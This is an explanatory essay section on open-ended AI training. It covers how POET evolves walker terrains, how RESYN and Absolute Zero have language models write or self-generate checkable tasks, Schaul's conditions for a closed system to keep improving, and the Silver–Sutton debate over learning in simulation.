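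A system can also be open-ended for only a while. AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month because the range of tasks and the size of its network were both limited. Any finite set of possible products has a similar ceiling, since the observer's error can never exceed the error on the hardest product.

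### How POET pairs walkers with terrains

POET was an early attempt to generate new tasks continually. In each task, a simulated two-legged walker has to cross an obstacle course seen from the side. A small neural network controls the walker's four motors. The walker earns points mainly for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

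POET works as follows:

1. Start with flat ground and a walker whose network has random settings.
2. Train each walker on its own terrain by trying 512 slightly different versions of its network and shifting the settings towards the versions that score best.
3. When a walker scores at least 200, make new terrains by randomly changing its terrain, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.
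4. Test the new terrains, and drop any where the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Give priority to those least like the terrains POET already has, and pair each new terrain with a walker.
5. At regular intervals, try the walkers on one another's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, replace the resident with a copy of the visitor.
6. When the number of active terrains exceeds a limit, such as 20, retire the oldest.

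For example, if three new terrains give scores of 20, 120 and 310, only the second can survive step 4. As the walkers improve, terrains that were once too hard come within the limits.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the detours mattered by taking terrains that POET had solved and training new walkers directly on each one with the same learning method.

| Terrain solved by POET | Best score from five direct training runs |
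|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very tall steps | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

None of the directly trained walkers scored close to 230. They learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, because standing still was safer than risking a fall. The researchers also tried starting walkers on flat ground and gradually adding obstacles until the terrain matched the target. With as much computing power as POET used, this often worked for easier targets but not harder ones.

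Transfers between terrains seem to explain much of the difference. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch, which worked well enough that it never learned to stand. POET moved a copy to a terrain with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat ground, where with further training it reached a score of 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. When the researchers switched transfers off, POET solved no terrains in the hardest category.

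The comparison with direct training favours POET because the test terrains were ones it had both invented and solved. The results therefore don't show that POET could solve a hard terrain that somebody chose in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee this. POET chose terrains without a fixed target, but it still trained every walker for the same kind of score.

### When the terrains run out

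The first version of POET described each terrain with a few numbers, such as stump height, gap width and ground roughness, and each number had a maximum. After about 20,000 rounds of training, it had almost stopped producing new challenges that it could solve.

Enhanced POET describes a terrain with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the ground height there. Random changes can add parts to this network, so the landscapes can become more and more intricate. In theory, such networks can produce any landscape.

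The new version also had to recognise new kinds of challenge without a list of obstacles, so Wang and colleagues ranked all the walkers on each terrain. A walker that holds one leg up wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it can step over tall stumps and may come first there. If a terrain changes the ranking, it probably tests a different skill.

Enhanced POET was still producing new, solvable terrains at a nearly steady rate after 60,000 rounds, but Wang and colleagues expect it to stop eventually because a walker with this body can cross only so many terrains. People overcame POET's first limit by noticing that it had stalled and giving it a richer way to describe terrains.

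### Worlds and puzzles written by models

Programmers could also have a model build the worlds. Hughes and colleagues suggest that learned simulators such as Genie, a model that generates what happens next in response to an agent's actions, could provide far more varied tasks than hand-built worlds. But a learned simulator can supply new situations without supplying new goals. Dreamer 4, for example, trains inside a learned simulator of Minecraft, but people chose its goal of finding a diamond.

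Language models can write tasks with goals as well. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords and asked it to write eight puzzle environments for each. Each environment is a program that produces puzzles at several difficulty levels and checks the answers. In one, the solver must find the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers, from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Filters removed nearly half of the environments, including many that the model always or never solved.

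The researchers then trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 puzzles from the remaining 418 environments. Its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 65.9% to 75.2%, and its score on the AIME 2024 maths contest rose from 9.8% to 14.0%. Spreading the same number of puzzles over more environments improved the results, which supports the idea that variety matters. But a different model wrote all of the learner's tasks before training began, so they couldn't get harder as the learner improved.

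### A model that sets its own exercises

In Absolute Zero, one language model both writes the tasks and solves them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built each task from a short program in the language Python, an input and the resulting output. The model has to work out one of the three from the others. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1:

| What the model sees | What it has to find |
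|---|---|
| The program and the input 4 | The output, 9 |
| The program and the output 9 | An input that works, such as 4 |
| A short description and examples, such as 1 → 3 and 4 → 9 | A program that also works on hidden examples |

To write a new task, the model looks at some of its earlier ones and tries to produce something different. The first example was a program that returns its input. Python runs each proposed program twice, and the system rejects any that crash, give two different outputs or use certain risky commands. Python also checks the solver's answers, so the system doesn't need an answer key written by people.

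The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The writer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts:

writer's reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, its success rate is 25% and the writer earns 0.75. If it succeeds in six, the writer earns only 0.25. The writer earns nothing for tasks that the solver always fails or always solves, since the solver has nothing to learn from them.

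The solver usually fails every attempt at an almost impossible task, so such tasks bring the writer little reward on average, even though the formula seems to favour them. If the solver's true chance of success on each of eight attempts is p, the writer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)<sup>8</sup>.

| Solver's true chance of success | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Writer's average reward |
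|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 90% | Almost 0 | 0.10 |

With eight attempts, the writer's average reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. As the solver gets better at one kind of task, the writer's reward for that kind falls, so the writer has to produce harder tasks. POET's score limits have a similar effect.

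### What the exercises achieved

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with others that trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on questions collected by people. They averaged the scores over three coding tests and six maths tests.

| Model | Human questions used | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding version, before Absolute Zero | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
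| Coding version, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1, trained on code | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ, trained on maths | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero, trained on maths | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero had the best overall score, partly because most of its rivals had specialised in one subject. Its maths improved a great deal even though it practised only on code, but the models trained on human maths questions were still better at maths. The tests allowed one answer per problem, so they don't show whether the model can now solve problems that its base model couldn't solve in hundreds of attempts.

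As with R1-Zero, the claim of "zero" human data excludes the human text and code used to train the base model. Stronger base models gained more. The version with extra training on code began with a lower maths score than the ordinary version (23.9 against 27.5) but finished slightly higher (39.1 against 38.4). Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. These results fit the view that learning from experience works best when it builds on human data.

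Rewarding the writer contributed little. Training both the writer and the solver raised the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8, while training only the solver still raised it to 45.4. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on tasks that Python could check, rather than from learning to write better ones. Leaving earlier tasks out of the writer's instructions had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this made the new tasks less varied.

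On tests similar to the practice tasks, the larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, but the smallest seemed to have levelled off. The cause may be its size more than a shortage of tasks, and the experiment doesn't show how long the larger models could have kept improving.

### Can a closed system keep improving?

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks how far this kind of learning could go in principle. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers a closed system, which receives nothing from outside once it has started. An outside observer judges whether the learner is improving, but the system never finds out what the observer thinks. Schaul argues that such a system can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

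1. **Feedback:** the system's own rewards must be informative and must keep agreeing with what the observer wants.
2. **Coverage:** the learner must keep producing experience that is varied enough to include whatever the observer cares about.
3. **Scale:** there must be enough memory and computing power.

Schaul expects the third condition to become easier to meet as computers improve, but more computing power doesn't guarantee the other two. In a closed system, a learner has no way to correct faulty feedback. Good feedback isn't enough either, because a learner that never tries a brilliant move can't learn from the reward for it.

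Schaul's example is a closed system whose observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The system contains a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures, and the learner earns a reward of 1 for each new proof of a statement in the collection. It can also state, prove and reuse its own lemmas. Over time, it might build enough useful lemmas to prove the hypothesis. The proof that arrived two years later didn't test this idea, because a model trained on human text produced it with a mathematician.

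Feedback is unusually easy to get in that example because a computer can check a proof. For language in general, Schaul proposes many separate games, each with rules and a score, because it is easier to write a good score for one narrow game than for everything at once. The system would then need only a rough way to judge which games are worth playing, and that judgment could be based on what the learner gained from a game.

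A learner could eventually write the games itself. Schaul points out that this step lacks a clear source of feedback, and considers it an open question whether measures such as learning progress would be enough. Absolute Zero's reward for the task writer is a measure of this kind, and it doesn't depend on whether the skill a task requires is useful for anything else. For example, if the writer keeps setting tasks that require working out the result of 40 letter swaps in a long random string, and the solver succeeds a quarter of the time, each task earns 0.75.

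### A new space or a bigger old one?

All these systems change the tasks that a learner faces, but each also has parts that its designers fixed.

| System | What changes | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| POET | The terrains | The types of obstacle, the walker's body, the scoring and the limits for too easy and too hard |
| Enhanced POET | The terrains, with almost any shape of ground | The walker's body, the scoring, the limits and the test of novelty |
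| Dreamer 4 | The situations the agent practises in | The recordings behind the simulator and the goal |
| Absolute Zero | The programs, inputs and outputs | Python, the three types of task, the checks and the writer's reward |

The strongest argument for calling this exploration is that every task these systems can produce was possible before they started. Enhanced POET can generate a mountain range, but it can't add a second walker or change the goal from crossing the terrain to building a bridge. Absolute Zero can write only programs that Python already allows. Once the original POET had exhausted its space of possible terrains, it could go no further until people enlarged that space.

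The best argument for transformation is that POET changes the terrain, which is as fixed for its walkers as the rules of Go are for AlphaGo Zero. The walkers then acquire skills that direct training never produced. People made a similar change when they chose new chess rules for AlphaZero to learn under, but POET makes its changes itself.

A fixed language is also less limiting than it sounds. Python can express any procedure a computer can carry out. If working within a fixed language ruled out transformation, Kekulé's benzene ring wouldn't count as a transformation, because he could describe it in the German chemists already spoke.

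This reply works for Python itself, but the three types of task and the checker exclude far more than the language does. Absolute Zero's tasks can cover what a program returns for the input 4, but not whether it returns an even number for every whole number, because running the program tests only one input at a time. They also can't cover whether a definition is illuminating or a game is elegant.

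In Wiggins's terms, these systems can change the validity rules of the tasks their learners face, but not the value rules the whole system uses to judge tasks. The POET researchers thought the reward should eventually change too, but left this for later work.

The products of these learners have also had little effect on human thinking so far. Most of the tasks Zhao and colleagues describe are familiar exercises, such as handling strings of text or calculating the area of a triangle from its sides. To transform a domain by Halina's standard, a system would have to produce a task or idea that changed how people approach the domain, as AlphaGo's moves did in Go.

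### Simulated worlds and the real one

Silver and Sutton both want machines to learn from experience, but they disagree about whether that experience can be simulated. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to have its agents learn in simulated worlds, where practice takes little time and few resources.

Sutton's objection rests on what he and Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains many other agents. In the podcast from Sequoia Capital, Sutton says of the world that "any simulation of it is microscopic". He told the investors interviewing him that he cared what was going on in their minds, which he could not learn from any simulator. A simulator also could not capture exactly how a particular robot's motors will wear.

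One of the interviewers, Sonya Huang, replied that several self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers had built those simulators and repeatedly corrected them after comparing them with real roads. He accepts simulation but wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience, so that they can correct errors in them without waiting for an engineer to notice.

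In Schaul's terms, the dispute is largely about coverage. A simulated world can provide endless practice and still leave out something that matters in the real one. This objection is weak in mathematics and programming, where a learner can practise on the real thing. Running a Python program, for example, shows what it does on a given input. The objection is stronger for robots and strongest for dealing with people.

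But a simulator doesn't have to be complete to be useful. The self-driving example suggests that an agent can learn general skills in a simplified world and adjust them later. Silver's plan could work the same way if his agents kept learning after they left the simulation. Sutton's objection would then apply only to agents that stopped learning when they left.

Javed's alternative also has a drawback, because an agent can correct its model of the world only after something happens that it didn't expect. For a program that routes internet traffic, the result might be a short delay, but a self-driving car might first discover its error on a busy road, where it could cause a crash.
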